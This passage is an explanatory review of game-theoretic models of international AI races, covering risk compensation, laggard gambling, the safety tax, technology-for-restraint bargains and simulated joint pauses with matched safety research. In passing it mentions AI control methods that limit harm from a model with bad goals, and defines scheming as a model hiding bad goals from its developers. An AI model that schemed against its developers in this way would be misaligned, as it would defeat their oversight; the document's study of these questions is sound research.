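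Developers who are somewhat careful operate well short of the boundary, so they have room to speed up, and a small improvement may have no effect on total safety. Total safety rises only once the cost of safety has fallen far enough that these developers reach the boundary too. The low-enmity example in *Safety Not Guaranteed* is similar, since lowering the full implementation risk reliably helps only when both states already deploy fully.

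The two accounts differ on how likely total risk is to rise. Modeling Cooperation calls this an edge case that is "highly unlikely to apply in practice". In the web app's model, it happens only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular mathematical rule decides who wins. *Safety Not Guaranteed* presents it as a main result. Part of the difference probably arises because that paper gives states only three choices, so a small change in risk can make a state jump from one to the next and change its behaviour a lot.

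A leader should therefore expect risk compensation to offset some of the benefit of shared safety research. It should worry about risk compensation outweighing the benefit mainly when the laggard is close to deploying a system it has been holding back. A laggard in that position is a careful one, which could also use the shared method to shorten the lead. Sharing with a careless laggard is safer in both respects.

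The boundary may move. If safer systems encourage researchers to develop more capable ones, even a developer at its limit will compensate somewhat, though Modeling Cooperation expects it to compensate less than developers far from the boundary.

### The capable but frustrated laggard

Stafford and colleagues find that rivals cut the most corners when they are neck and neck in some races, but not in others. A laggard that badly wants to avoid losing, and whose technology gives it a real chance of winning, may gamble on a system it barely understands. If it caught up, it could get the same performance from a version it understood better.

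The result depends on enmity and on what the paper calls low-tech performance, which is the chance that an attempt with a level 1 version ends the race in victory or disaster. The product of the two determines which of three outcomes occurs.

| Enmity × low-tech performance | What the laggard does while behind | Effect of catching up |
|---|---|---|
| Above a threshold τ | Deploys a version it barely understands | Risk falls |
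| Between twice the partial implementation risk and τ | Waits | Risk rises |
| At or below twice the partial implementation risk | Waits, as does the leader | None, since neither deploys before full mastery |

The value of τ depends on the model's other parameters. The paper proves that a close race is safer under high enmity when the partial implementation risk is low, the full implementation risk is moderate, and knowledge grows either slowly enough or fast enough. Numerical checks suggest that this also holds across a wider range of conditions.

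An example shows why a laggard would gamble. The paper's own illustration uses a full implementation risk of 11%, a partial implementation risk of 1% and a 1% chance per period of moving up a level. If low-tech performance is 0.14, a laggard that deploys its level 1 version wins 3% of the time and causes a disaster 11% of the time, while a leader that deploys a version of the same capability wins 13% of the time and causes a disaster 1% of the time.

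At an enmity of 0.9, the laggard loses an average of 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.13 = 0.127 when the leader makes an attempt, and 0.11 when the laggard makes one itself. Both attempts have the same 14% chance of ending the race, so the laggard would rather the race ended with its own attempt, even though that attempt is almost four times as likely to cause a disaster as to win. At an enmity of 0.5, the laggard loses only 0.075 from the leader's attempt, so it waits.

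A leader deciding whether to share its knowledge wants to know what happens if the laggard catches up. The table compares this hostile race with the earlier, less hostile one, at a full implementation risk of 22%.

| Race | Chance of disaster | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (e = 0.3) | 4% → 9% | 0.90 → 0.78 | 0.73 → 0.78 |
| Hostile (e = 0.9) | 41% → 7% | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.16 → 0.51 |

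In the mild race, helping the laggard is a mistake from the leader's point of view. The laggard had been waiting, but once the two are level, both start to deploy. The leader loses its advantage, and the world becomes more dangerous.

In the hostile race, the leader gives away its entire lead and is still slightly better off, because the danger falls by so much. But it gains only 0.02 while the laggard gains 0.35, about 15 times as much. Under Grieco's formula, a leader would refuse to share if k, its sensitivity to the gap in gains, were above roughly 0.07. Even a leader that ignored relative gains might hesitate, since a small error in its estimates could turn a gain of 0.02 into a loss.

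The leader mostly gives up safety knowledge here. Both states deploy level 1 versions before and after the laggard catches up, and the leader's advantage was that it could do so with less danger. The model also holds the chance of a harmless failure fixed, so every disaster the laggard learns to avoid becomes a win. If some of those disasters became harmless failures instead, the leader would keep more of its advantage and gain more from sharing.

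None of this applies to a laggard that is very far behind. If its technology has little chance of working, it waits, however much it hates its rival, and the total risk is often at its lowest. As it begins to catch up, it becomes capable enough to gamble. For a leader facing a bitter rival, giving a very weak laggard just enough help to reach that point could therefore be worse than giving it no help, or enough to bring it level.

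The leader may also become less careful. When a disaster would hit both states, a leader facing a reckless laggard sometimes deploys a riskier version to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. The paper's two main results still hold in an extension where an accident harms only the state that causes it, which removes this motive. They also hold with more than two states.

Stafford and colleagues warn outsiders against trying to manage the gap based on these results, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. In their calculations, lower enmity never increased the danger. In their model, the laggard gambles only when doing so improves its expected payoff, and experiments are needed to test whether people who fall behind behave this way.

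### The cost of safety

Narrowing the gap can also make a race safer or more dangerous depending on how much performance a developer must give up to be safe. Jensen and colleagues put this cost, the safety tax, into a formula. A developer's performance is

p = B × (computing power spent on performance)^β

and safety, measured as the odds that the system does not cause a disaster, is

s = A × (computing power spent on safety)^α ÷ p^θ.

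A and B are the developer's productivity in each kind of work, and α and β describe how quickly results improve with extra computing power. The tax is θ, and at θ = 1, doubling performance halves the odds of a safe outcome unless the developer spends more on safety. The tax can be negative if customers only want safe systems. For example, few people would buy a self-driving car that performed well but crashed.

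If a developer doubles its computing power for both purposes, its safety changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, safety rises by 19% when θ is 0.5 and falls by 29% when θ is 2. Jensen and colleagues find that, for identical competitors, cheaper computing power makes a disaster more likely whenever θ exceeds α/β. Shared research that let both states get more out of each chip would work like a price cut, so it could make the race more dangerous if the tax was high, even if the researchers meant it as safety work.

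The earlier results on subsidies, for races in which either competitor could cause a disaster, depend on this tax. Narrowing the gap is dangerous when θ is high, and widening it is dangerous when θ is low. A leader that wants to help a laggard might therefore do better to share methods that reduce the tax before sharing anything that narrows the gap.

When two competitors differ in how costly they think a disaster would be, subsidising the less worried one is often better for safety. If that competitor falls behind, it cuts corners to keep up, whereas a more worried one compromises less on safety. A frustrated laggard cuts corners in much the same way.

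The answer can change if the competitors differ instead in how difficult they think safety is. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the disagreement is large enough, it is better to subsidise the competitor that thinks safety is difficult. Subsidising a competitor that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often makes the race more dangerous. Very large subsidies avoid this because they leave the other side unable to compete and let the recipient concentrate on safety.

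### Learning how close the rival is

States that work together on safety also learn about each other's capabilities. In the Precipice race, this often makes a disaster more likely, but that model assumes that the state with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, let luck play a part. If the two states' scores are x and y, the first one wins with probability

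e^(mx) / (e^(mx) + e^(my))

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718… and not enmity. The number m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how much a small advantage in performance matters. With a score 0.2 above its rival's, a state wins 55% of the time at m = 1, 73% at m = 5 and 88% at m = 10. As m grows without limit, the model turns back into the Precipice race.

Higher decisiveness usually means more danger, because cutting corners then raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also changes the effect of information. States that learn they are far apart in capability feel less pressure to cut corners, because the leader's position is secure and the laggard has little hope of winning. States that learn they are close cut back drastically on safety. In an example with an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than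 private knowledge when m is above about 6, and less dangerous below that. If neither state knows even its own capability, the race is always at least as safe as when each knows only its own.

They suggest that decisiveness rises as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast how long the remaining work would take, and the race became faster and more secretive. If AI follows the same path, openness about capabilities would be safest early on and most dangerous near the end.

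Two Cold War cases illustrate the two effects. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production but offered no proof. American officials believed they were far behind and raced to build more missiles, and by 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The Sputnik launch in October 1957 publicly proved that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. The paper has only one case for each combination of gap and secrecy, so the cases don't test the mechanism.

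How a leader shares research therefore matters as well as what it shares. Joint work with a distant laggard may calm the race by showing the laggard how far behind it is. Late in a race against a close rival, a leader would do better to publish a finished method, which reveals less about its best systems than months of work in the same laboratory would.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's system is dangerous. The changed version of the open race, which treated the dangers as fixed, gave the leader a strong reason to share in that case. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states respond to the added danger by becoming less careful. Each state bears the full loss of speed from its own caution, while the benefit now depends partly on what its rival does. If neither state knows any capabilities, enmity is 0.9 and the loser's precautions count for as much as the winner's,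 both states choose only 55% of the safety they would choose if only the winner's precautions mattered, unless that race was safe enough for them to take full precautions anyway. Making the laggard's system safer matters more when it can do harm from second place, but the laggard then has less reason to do that work itself.

### Trading technology for restraint

The discussion so far has assumed that the leader asks for nothing in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary working paper, examines a bargain in which the leader shares some of its technology and the laggard agrees to stay out of the race. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons.

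In the model, each state can pay for research in every period. Research may produce a discovery, and it may also cause an accident that harms both states. One of the discoveries, though nobody knows which, is "transformative AI", which ends the race and gives the winner a lasting advantage. Under the bargain, the laggard does no research, and each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one of its older ones, so the gap stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, each goes back to choosing whether to race or drop out.

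The leader is then certain to finish first, and the laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research. Fewer accidents happen because only one state is experimenting, and the laggard receives technology the leader has already tried out.

Whether both states accept the deal depends on the gap between them. When ordinary discoveries bring only small benefits, a laggard that is far enough behind accepts the deal or drops out without one. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect. When ordinary discoveries are more valuable, a laggard without a deal keeps researching however far behind it is, and both states may accept only if the gap is moderate. In the paper's example, the deal works when the leader is two discoveries ahead. At a gap of one, the laggard refuses because it has a good chance of overtaking. At three or more, the leader refuses because it expects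 to win anyway.

High stakes can make this bargain easier to reach. In the example, winning is worth 1 per period and losing costs 4. If losing costs only 1, the leader refuses to share at any gap, because it has too little to fear from a race. If ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, the two states can't reach a deal at any gap, because each wants to keep or develop those discoveries for itself.

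Money is sometimes a poor substitute for shared technology. If the leader paid the laggard to stay out of the race, the gap would widen until the laggard could no longer threaten to return, and the leader would then have no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this won't accept the first payment. Sharing technology keeps the laggard strong enough to re-enter the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its word. The problem with payments arises when ordinary discoveries come quickly and transformative AI is a long way off. In other cases payments work too, and in some of them only payments work.

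The bargain doesn't always require perfect monitoring. In one variant the laggard can do research in secret, and in another the leader can hide its discoveries. The bargain holds in some cases of each, for instance when transformative AI is so distant that secret research isn't worth its cost. Neither variant covers the case where both states cheat in secret at the same time, which two suspicious rivals might fear.

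In this model, the technology transferred is not safety research, and neither state chooses how careful to be. The leader could offer safety research in exchange for the laggard giving up the race only if the laggard wanted it enough. A careless laggard, whose systems worry the leader most, would probably value it least, so the leader might have to offer something else as well.

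## When a safety requirement holds back a release

A careful laggard has a practical reason to want safety research, since it may let the laggard release a finished system sooner. A developer that refuses to release a dangerous system needs both a capable system and enough knowledge to make it safe. It has to wait for whichever comes later:

release month = the later of the capability month and the safety month.

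Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gave a similar account in his 2025 essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* Each developer has a capability frontier (the most powerful system it has developed so far) and a safety range (the most powerful system it could develop safely). A developer should keep its frontier within its safety range. Rivals can differ in both, and each can extend the other's safety range by sharing research.

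The three illustrative cases below use invented months. In each, the leader's system is capable enough at month 12 and the laggard's at month 18, giving the leader a six-month capability lead. The arrows show the change when the two states share safety research.

| Case | Leader's release | Laggard's release | Leader's head start in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Both wait for safety, the laggard longer | 14 → 13 | 24 → 18 | 10 → 5 |
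| 2. The leader waits, the laggard ignores safety | 20 → 15 | 18 → 18 | −2 → 3 |
| 3. Neither waits for safety | 12 → 12 | 18 → 18 | 6 → 6 |

### Case 1: a laggard that waits longer

Without sharing, the leader finishes its system at month 12 but doesn't know enough about safety to release it until month 14. The laggard finishes at month 18 and has to wait until month 24. With sharing, both know enough by month 13, so the leader releases one month earlier and the laggard six months earlier. This cuts the leader's head start from ten months to five.

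The leader's head start equals its capability lead, plus the laggard's wait, minus its own wait. Here that is 6 + 6 − 2 = 10 months before sharing and 6 + 0 − 1 = 5 months after. Sharing safety research shortens the waits but doesn't change the capability lead, so the head start can shrink by at most the laggard's original wait of six months. The leader loses all six if it shares a method it already uses and gets nothing back. In that case, the leader releases at month 14 and the laggard at month 18.

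The leader still releases first, so a government that cares only about finishing first has lost nothing yet. But a shorter delay would now put the leader behind. Suppose a fault found only in the leader's model delays its release by seven months. The leader would then release at month 21 without sharing, three months before the laggard, but at month 20 with sharing, two months after the laggard.

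The forum post *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* argues that the United States should publish its alignment methods, because if it classified a new method, adversaries would continue with less safe ones and the risk of someone losing control would stay the same. That argument applies to a laggard that would release its system anyway, but not to the laggard in Case 1.

### Case 2: a laggard that ignores safety

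Now the leader doesn't know enough about safety to release until month 20, and the laggard releases at month 18 without checking. The leader has more capable developers but comes second because it is careful.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith uses the phrase "burning a lead" to describe a developer using its advantage to do extra safety work. The developer has only as much time for this work as the length of its lead. In Case 2, the leader is six months ahead but needs eight months for the work.

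The leader may then be tempted to release early. Carlsmith gives an example in which a country faces a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first and 60% if its competitor does. If the competitor is certain to rush, the country has a strong argument for rushing too, even though the risk would be only 10% if neither did. If shared research brings the leader's safety month forward to 15, the leader can be careful and still finish three months ahead, so it no longer has this temptation. The laggard saves no time, and its system becomes safer only if it uses the research.

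It is less clear who would supply the research. A laggard that ignores safety probably has little to offer, and it would give up first place by helping. If enmity is 0.5 and the dangers are those of the original open race (10% if the leader wins, 40% if the laggard does), sharing raises the leader's payoff from 0.30 to 0.90 but lowers the laggard's from 0.60 to 0.45. The laggard would gain only if enmity were below a third. The leader may have to rely on universities or third countries instead.

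If no help arrives, the leader could drop out of the race and still publish safety research. Carlsmith thinks dropping out would probably free more of a developer's resources for such work. In Case 2, though, the leader would be publishing for a laggard that has so far ignored safety.

### Case 3: no delay to remove

If neither state delays releases for safety, sharing safety research changes the risk but not the release dates. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) places the United States and China close to this case. It claims that both are keeping the safety tax as low as they can to go faster, and its evidence includes AI laboratories that shut down their safety teams. But a company that closes its safety team might still hold back a system it considered dangerous, and OpenAI and Anthropic delayed some of their work over safety in 2026.

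Developers in Case 3 will use a shared method only if it takes little time and effort to apply. They will probably ignore one that takes two months. The leader would do best to share methods that are quick and easy to apply, even if more demanding ones work better.

### How a rushed developer spends a gain in safety

The three cases assume a fixed safety standard, so a developer that has met it uses any further gain to save time. A real developer might relax or tighten its standard in response to its rival. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a "rushed reasonable developer", which takes the risks of AI seriously but is in a hurry, for example because it has a competitor a year behind and thinks letting that competitor catch up would be disastrous. Such a developer weighs the danger from its own system against the danger that others create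 while it waits.

The post has no numbers, so here is another illustration. Suppose the leader's system has a 40% chance of causing a disaster if released today. Safety work reduces that chance at a continuous rate of 10% a month, while each month of waiting adds one percentage point of danger from the laggard. Adding the two dangers together gives

total danger = 0.4 × e^(−0.1d) + 0.01d

where d is the number of months the leader waits and e is 2.718…, not enmity. The total is lowest when another month of work would reduce the first danger by exactly as much as it adds to the second. That happens after about 14 months.

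| What changes | Months the leader waits | Danger from leader's system | Danger from laggard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.9 | 10% | 13.9% |
| A finished method halves the starting danger to 20% | 6.9 | 10% | 6.9% |
| Safety work becomes twice as fast | 10.4 | 5% | 10.4% |
| The laggard becomes half as dangerous | 20.8 | 5% | 10.4% |
| The laggard becomes twice as dangerous | 6.9 | 20% | 13.9% |

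If the leader receives a finished safety method, it uses the whole gain to release its system sooner, and the system is as dangerous at release as it would have been without the method. Despite this risk compensation, total danger falls because the laggard has less time to cause a disaster. If the leader receives tools that speed up safety work, it uses part of the gain to make its system safer.

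The last two rows show what can happen when the leader gives a method to the laggard. If the method makes the laggard less dangerous, the leader can wait longer and so releases a safer system. But if the method mainly helps the laggard release sooner, the monthly danger may rise, and the leader then hurries its own release.

Redwood Research warns that this kind of reasoning fails when a developer adopts safety measures to satisfy someone else, such as regulators or poorly informed staff. The safety month is then when those people are satisfied. A shared method that impressed the laggard's regulators but did little for safety would bring a dangerous release forward. Redwood Research favours techniques, such as AI control, that still work when a company isn't sincerely trying. Control methods limit the harm a model can do even if it has bad goals, and outsiders can evaluate them more reliably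 than alignment. A leader that distrusts the laggard's motives has the same reason to share control methods first.

A gain in safety can also free computing power. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), giving more computing power to safety takes it away from customers or capability research. A laggard that receives safety research could cut its own safety work and bring its capability month forward. This effect is probably small. In Gan's scenario, a developer puts 50% of its computing power into capability research and 5% into safety. By the paper's formula, moving the whole 5% into capability research would shorten an 18-month period of rapid progress by only about half a month.

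### Old solutions and new problems

The leader meets new safety problems first because it is the first to train more capable systems. Gan separates the danger of training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, from the danger of having a model in use. The leader also has little time to prepare, because some safety research has to wait until there is a model to study. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that racing leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability.

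Sharing an old solution, one that the leader's systems already use, can bring forward only the laggard's safety month. A new problem delays the leader's next system, and the laggard won't encounter that problem until later.

Suppose the leader's next system is capable enough at month 24 and the laggard's at month 30. Both systems have a new fault. Either state could fix it alone by working on a finished system for eight months, or the two could fix it together on the leader's system in four. Which state gains more from working together depends on what the laggard would have done otherwise.

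| Laggard's behaviour without joint research | Releases without joint research (leader, laggard) | Releases with it | Leader's head start in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the fault itself | 32, 38 | 28, 30 | 6 → 2 |
| Copies the leader's fix when the leader releases | 32, 32 | 28, 30 | 0 → 2 |
| Ignores the fault | 32, 30 | 28, 30 | −2 → 2 |

Joint research saves the leader four months in every row, whereas handing over an old solution saves it none. Joint research lengthens the leader's head start only if the laggard would otherwise have copied the fix or ignored the fault. If the laggard would have had to find its own fix, it saves eight months, because the problem is already solved when its system is ready.

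Rivals may often copy each other's safety methods. Redwood Research notes that advances in capability spread between AI companies through products, new hires, conversations and hacking. Safety methods probably spread in similar ways, though more slowly between hostile states than between neighbouring companies.

Joint research on a new problem could expose sensitive information, a risk that handing over an old solution avoids. The laggard's researchers can't study a fault that appears only in the leader's unreleased model unless the leader gives them some access to that model.

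### Methods that do not transfer

A safety method developed for one state's systems may not work on its rival's, because the rival may train its models differently or lack the tools the method needs. If so, sharing it would help the laggard less, and the leader would lose less of its head start.

Some safety knowledge should transfer better than the rest. Carlsmith distinguishes the alignment problem itself, which is a fact of nature, from how competently people respond to it. He counts as part of the problem, for example, which kinds of training lead a model to scheme, meaning to hide bad goals from its developers. A finding about this would hold for any laggard that trained its models in the same way, while software built around the leader's own models might need a lot of rework. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* recommends publishing code, training procedures and evaluation benchmarks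 so that others can fully reproduce a method, which would also make the method easier to adapt.

Even poor transfer may not protect the leader's head start. In Case 1, sharing brings the laggard's safety month forward by 11 months, from 24 to 13, but only the first six bring its release forward. A method that gave the laggard 55% of the intended benefit would therefore shorten the leader's head start as much as one that transferred perfectly. At 25%, the laggard would release after about 21 months, and the leader would keep a head start of about eight. In Case 2, the leader receives the research and needs only a little over two of the five months it could gain to regain first place.

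Partial transfer also reduces danger more than proportionally, if knowledge works as it does in Gan's scenario. In that scenario, two years of safety research reduce the later danger to about 13% of what it would have been. A laggard that could use half of that knowledge would still reduce the danger to 36%, and one that could use a quarter would reduce it to 60%.

We can only guess how well real safety methods transfer. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader and a laggard, and states as an assumption that the laggard's safety knowledge grows at half the leader's full-speed rate.

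### Racing towards a rising safety threshold

Unlike the states in the release-date cases, the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model change their speed of development in response to each other. The paper suggests that its results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Each firm picks a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), while the safety threshold rises at a constant speed g. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's rises, with α larger than β.

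Both firms face the same threshold, so the model can show the effects of faster shared progress, but not whether a leader should start sharing.

The results are simplest if, above the threshold, the disaster rate jumps to a constant λ. When λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), two firms that start level on the threshold can't sustain permanent restraint. When λ is above (1 − g)α, restraint is an equilibrium and all-out racing isn't. Between the two values, either restraint or all-out racing is possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

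With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so at λ = 0.9 the firms might race or hold back. If shared research raised g above 0.55, the upper cutoff would fall below 0.9, and all-out racing would no longer be an equilibrium.

Stronger rivalry lets the firms sustain restraint at a lower level of danger. If β rises from 1 to 1.5, the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.25, because each firm's progress cancels more of the other's profits and they gain less from advancing together. This doesn't show that hostile states would be more restrained, since β measures the harm from a rival's progress at every moment, while enmity measures the loss from the rival's final victory.

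A firm that is ahead loses its lead if it shows restraint. In the equilibrium with restraint, the laggard races until it draws level, and the leader decides how far above the threshold to go before it pauses, if it pauses at all. A leader that is already far above the threshold races forever, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and facing danger for too long. A large enough advance in shared safety research could make pausing worthwhile again for such a leader.

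Fudenberg and Koh give an example, this time with danger that grows with distance above the threshold. The leader starts exactly on the threshold, slightly ahead of the laggard. If the leader slows to the threshold's speed, the laggard catches up, and if both then keep to that speed, they stay safe permanently. But if the laggard would keep racing, slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader and racing at once is worth 0.3448, so the leader races for a gain of about 1.5%. Whether the leader should let the laggard catch up therefore depends on what the laggard would do next. The same is true when a leader gives up part of its lead by sharing an old solution. If the danger is high enough, however, a brief slowdown benefits the leader even if the laggard never stops racing.

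Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can hide its unreleased models for a period L, it can race undetected and build a lasting lead of L(1 − g). At g = 0.5, six months of secrecy give it a lead worth three months of full-speed progress. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint may survive only if L is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) suggest in *Racing to Ruin* that outside evaluators with access to a firm's internal work could shorten this period. They found a similar danger in a race where stopping is final and there is no safety research. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both may stop in time, but if detection is slow enough, racing until disaster can be an equilibrium.

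In the Precipice race, by contrast, learning about a rival's capabilities often raised the risk, because each state chose its level of safety only once. Firms have less reason to fear being overtaken in secret if they can see a rival speed up and can respond. Joint safety research that gave each state a regular view of the other's unreleased models might help both hold back.

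## A simulated race between a leader and a laggard

*Agreements Have a Clock*, a November 2026 preprint by the economist Li Gan, also studies joint restraint. It simulates a leader and a laggard that develop AI month by month, each building up its own safety knowledge. Gan can therefore measure how much the risk falls when the laggard knows as much about safety as the leader.

Gan, the sole author, describes the inputs as illustrative. Several are judgements from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), a set of tentative proposals that AI forecasters worked out over most of a week. The percentages below therefore describe a scenario rather than a forecast.

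### Capability, compute and safety knowledge

The simulation measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader gets from 0 to 1 in 18 months. Like the developer in Gan's other scenario, it uses 50% of its computing power for capability research and 5% for safety research. Its computing power doubles every six months, but a developer needs four times as much to double its research speed. Better systems also speed up research, so the leader takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the scale and only 3 to cover the second.

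The danger from each state's systems is

danger per month = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

where h is the danger of having a system in use for a month, k is the danger of each unit of capability gained, and speed is how fast capability is rising. Both h and k grow with capability. S is the state's safety knowledge, and e is 2.718…, not enmity. Each extra unit of S cuts the danger to about 37% of what it was, at the current level of capability and at every later one. A pause brings the speed to zero, which removes the k term, and the remaining danger shrinks as safety research continues.

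The leader normally gains 0.086 units of safety knowledge a month, and the laggard gains half that. If both start from zero, the leader has 1.55 units after 18 months and the laggard has 0.78. At equal capability and speed, the laggard's systems would then be a little over twice as dangerous as the leader's.

### Why a six-month lead takes twelve months to close

The laggard starts six months behind and advances at a speed of

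own research + δ × gap

where the gap is the leader's lead in capability and δ is the share of it that diffusion closes each month. In the simulation δ is 10.6%, and diffusion supplies 81% of the laggard's progress at the start.

Suppose the leader stops and, for simplicity, the laggard's own research runs at a constant speed. A six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time then imply that diffusion closes 13.3% of the remaining gap each month, while the laggard's own research closes 3.4% of the original gap. Together they close about a sixth of the gap in the first month. At that speed the laggard would catch up in six months, but it slows down because it has less left to copy as the gap narrows. It closes 41% of the gap in the first three months and 69% in the first six, then takes another six months to close the rest.

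The catch-up time in this version is

ln(1 + u) / δ

where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops. With u at 3.9, that gives ln(4.9)/0.133, or about 12 months.

The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption in the model. The AI Futures Project judged that the United States was four to eight months ahead and that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers halted. Gan took a six-month lead and a one-year catch-up time and worked backwards to find how much the laggard must be copying. The result is sensitive to the lead. With the same catch-up time, the simplified version of the model gives a diffusion share of 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead.

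A laggard that does more of its own research catches up sooner. If the lead stays at six months but diffusion supplies only 41% of the laggard's initial progress, catch-up time falls to 7.6 months, and with no diffusion it falls to six months. A leader that knows only the length of its lead therefore can't tell how long it could stop before the laggard catches up.

### Where the danger comes from

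The chance of a disaster depends heavily on when the danger ends. Under a first-finish rule, the danger from both states ends as soon as either reaches capability 1, perhaps because the winner uses its system to disarm the threat from the other. Under a both-finish rule, each state's systems stay dangerous until that state reaches 1. Gan uses the first-finish rule as the baseline but calls it a substantive assumption. The laggard races at full speed in every row below.

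| Leader's policy | Disaster from leader's systems | Disaster from laggard's systems | Total, first-finish rule | Total, both-finish rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 67% | 13% | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, with safety research | 19% | 10% | 29% | 94% |
| Capability research cut from 50% to 2.5% of compute | 24% | 33% | 57% | 83% |
| Capability research 5%, safety research 25% | 11% | 31% | 41% | 86% |
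| Ceiling on the leader's monthly danger | 49% | 47% | 97% | 99% |

(Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

In the full-speed race, most of the danger comes from the leader, which builds the most capable systems first. The laggard is only about a third of the way up the scale when the leader finishes.

In the third row, the leader slows down but never loses its lead. It takes about 38 months to finish instead of 18, and its safety knowledge more than doubles in that time. The laggard spends the same 38 months building more capable systems while learning about safety at half the leader's rate. Its systems now account for 33 of the 57 percentage points of risk.

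A ceiling on danger does worse than no policy. It slows the leader mostly at the end, when its systems are most dangerous, which lets the laggard nearly catch up in capability with much less safe systems. Without a laggard, the ceiling would cut the leader's risk from 75% to 65%.

These figures qualify the argument that a leader should use its lead for extra safety work. Slowing down makes the leader's own systems safer, but if the laggard keeps racing, a growing part of the danger comes from the laggard's systems. The leader can reduce that part only by slowing the laggard down or making those systems safer.

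### Safety knowledge that reaches the laggard

Gan tests two ways of making the laggard safer. In one, the laggard learns about safety at the leader's normal rate. In the other, it keeps its own slower rate but also adopts half of what the leader learns. The paper reports results only under the both-finish rule, so the first two rows of the table below are this reference's own estimates of the missing results. They come from a step-by-step calculation with the paper's equations, which also reproduces the paper's 80% and 57%.

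| Leader's policy | Rule | No sharing | Laggard learns at leader's normal rate | Laggard adopts half of leader's progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | First-finish | 80% | about 78% | about 78% |
| Capability research at 2.5% | First-finish | 57% | about 39% | about 39% |
| Full speed | Both-finish | 99% | 94% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, with safety research | Both-finish | 94% | 62% | 47% |
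| Capability research 7.7%, safety research 25% | Both-finish | 90% | 51% | 35% |

Sharing safety research achieves little in a full-speed race. Under the first-finish rule, the laggard's systems cause only a small part of the danger, and sharing does not make the leader's own systems safer. Under the both-finish rule, each state's own rush to the top still carries a risk of roughly 75%, which leaves only about a 6% chance of avoiding both dangers.

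When the leader slows down, the same knowledge removes about 18 percentage points of risk under the first-finish rule and between 32 and 55 under the both-finish rule. The laggard poses more danger in this case, so there is more to remove, and safety knowledge has more time to build up before the laggard reaches the most dangerous levels. In the last two rows, the leader also does extra safety research, so receiving half of its progress helps the laggard more than learning at the leader's normal rate would.

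The benefit is limited, however. In the 2.5% case, making the laggard's systems perfectly safe would still leave a risk of about 30%. This is more than the 24% that the leader's systems cause in the simulation, because in some races where the laggard's system causes a disaster, the leader's system would otherwise have caused one later.

### Matched safety research during a joint pause

In the model, risk falls most when both states pause. Under the first-finish rule, a 12-month joint pause lowers the chance of disaster to 27%, a 24-month pause to 7% and a 36-month pause to 2.3%. These figures cover the pause and the race that follows it. Under the both-finish rule, a 24-month pause still leaves a 79% risk, because the laggard has to go through the whole dangerous period after the pause.

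Gan then adds a term to the agreement that commits the laggard to doing as much safety research as the leader, so that the two have equal safety knowledge throughout. The added term lowers the risk after a 36-month pause from 2.3% to 1.6%, a 32% reduction. The reduction is 22% for a 12-month pause and 39% for a 24-month pause.

Matched research matters much more if AI develops slowly. In a version of the simulation where the leader would need 36 months at full speed instead of 18, a 36-month joint pause leaves a risk of 10.3%, with 8.9 points coming from the laggard's less safe systems. Matched research lowers the total risk to 1.5%.

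Matched research also makes the pause easier to sustain. In Gan's game, each government compares the following payoffs.

| What the two states do | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 each |
| One secretly advances and the other doesn't respond | 3.2 for the cheat, 0.6 for the other |
| Both race | 1.0 each |

Inspections discourage cheating because a state that catches its rival cheating in time restarts its own programme, and the cheat gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. The cheat must go unnoticed until it catches up with the paused leader, so the catch-up time is also the time available for detection. A shorter catch-up time requires more inspection, and neither state will pay more for inspection than it gains from the pause. With Gan's numbers, the two states can agree on enough inspection only if catching up takes at least 6.9 months.

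Catch-up time shrinks during the pause because both states keep adding chips. A laggard that started to cheat after one year would need 8.6 months to catch up, while one that started after two years would need 5.7 months. Catch-up time drops below 6.9 months in month 18.9, and from then on the states can no longer sustain the pause.

Matched safety research raises the value of pausing from 2.5 to 2.6, which makes cheating less tempting and each state willing to pay more for inspection. The shortest workable catch-up time falls from 6.9 to 5.4 months, so the states can sustain the pause until month 25.5.

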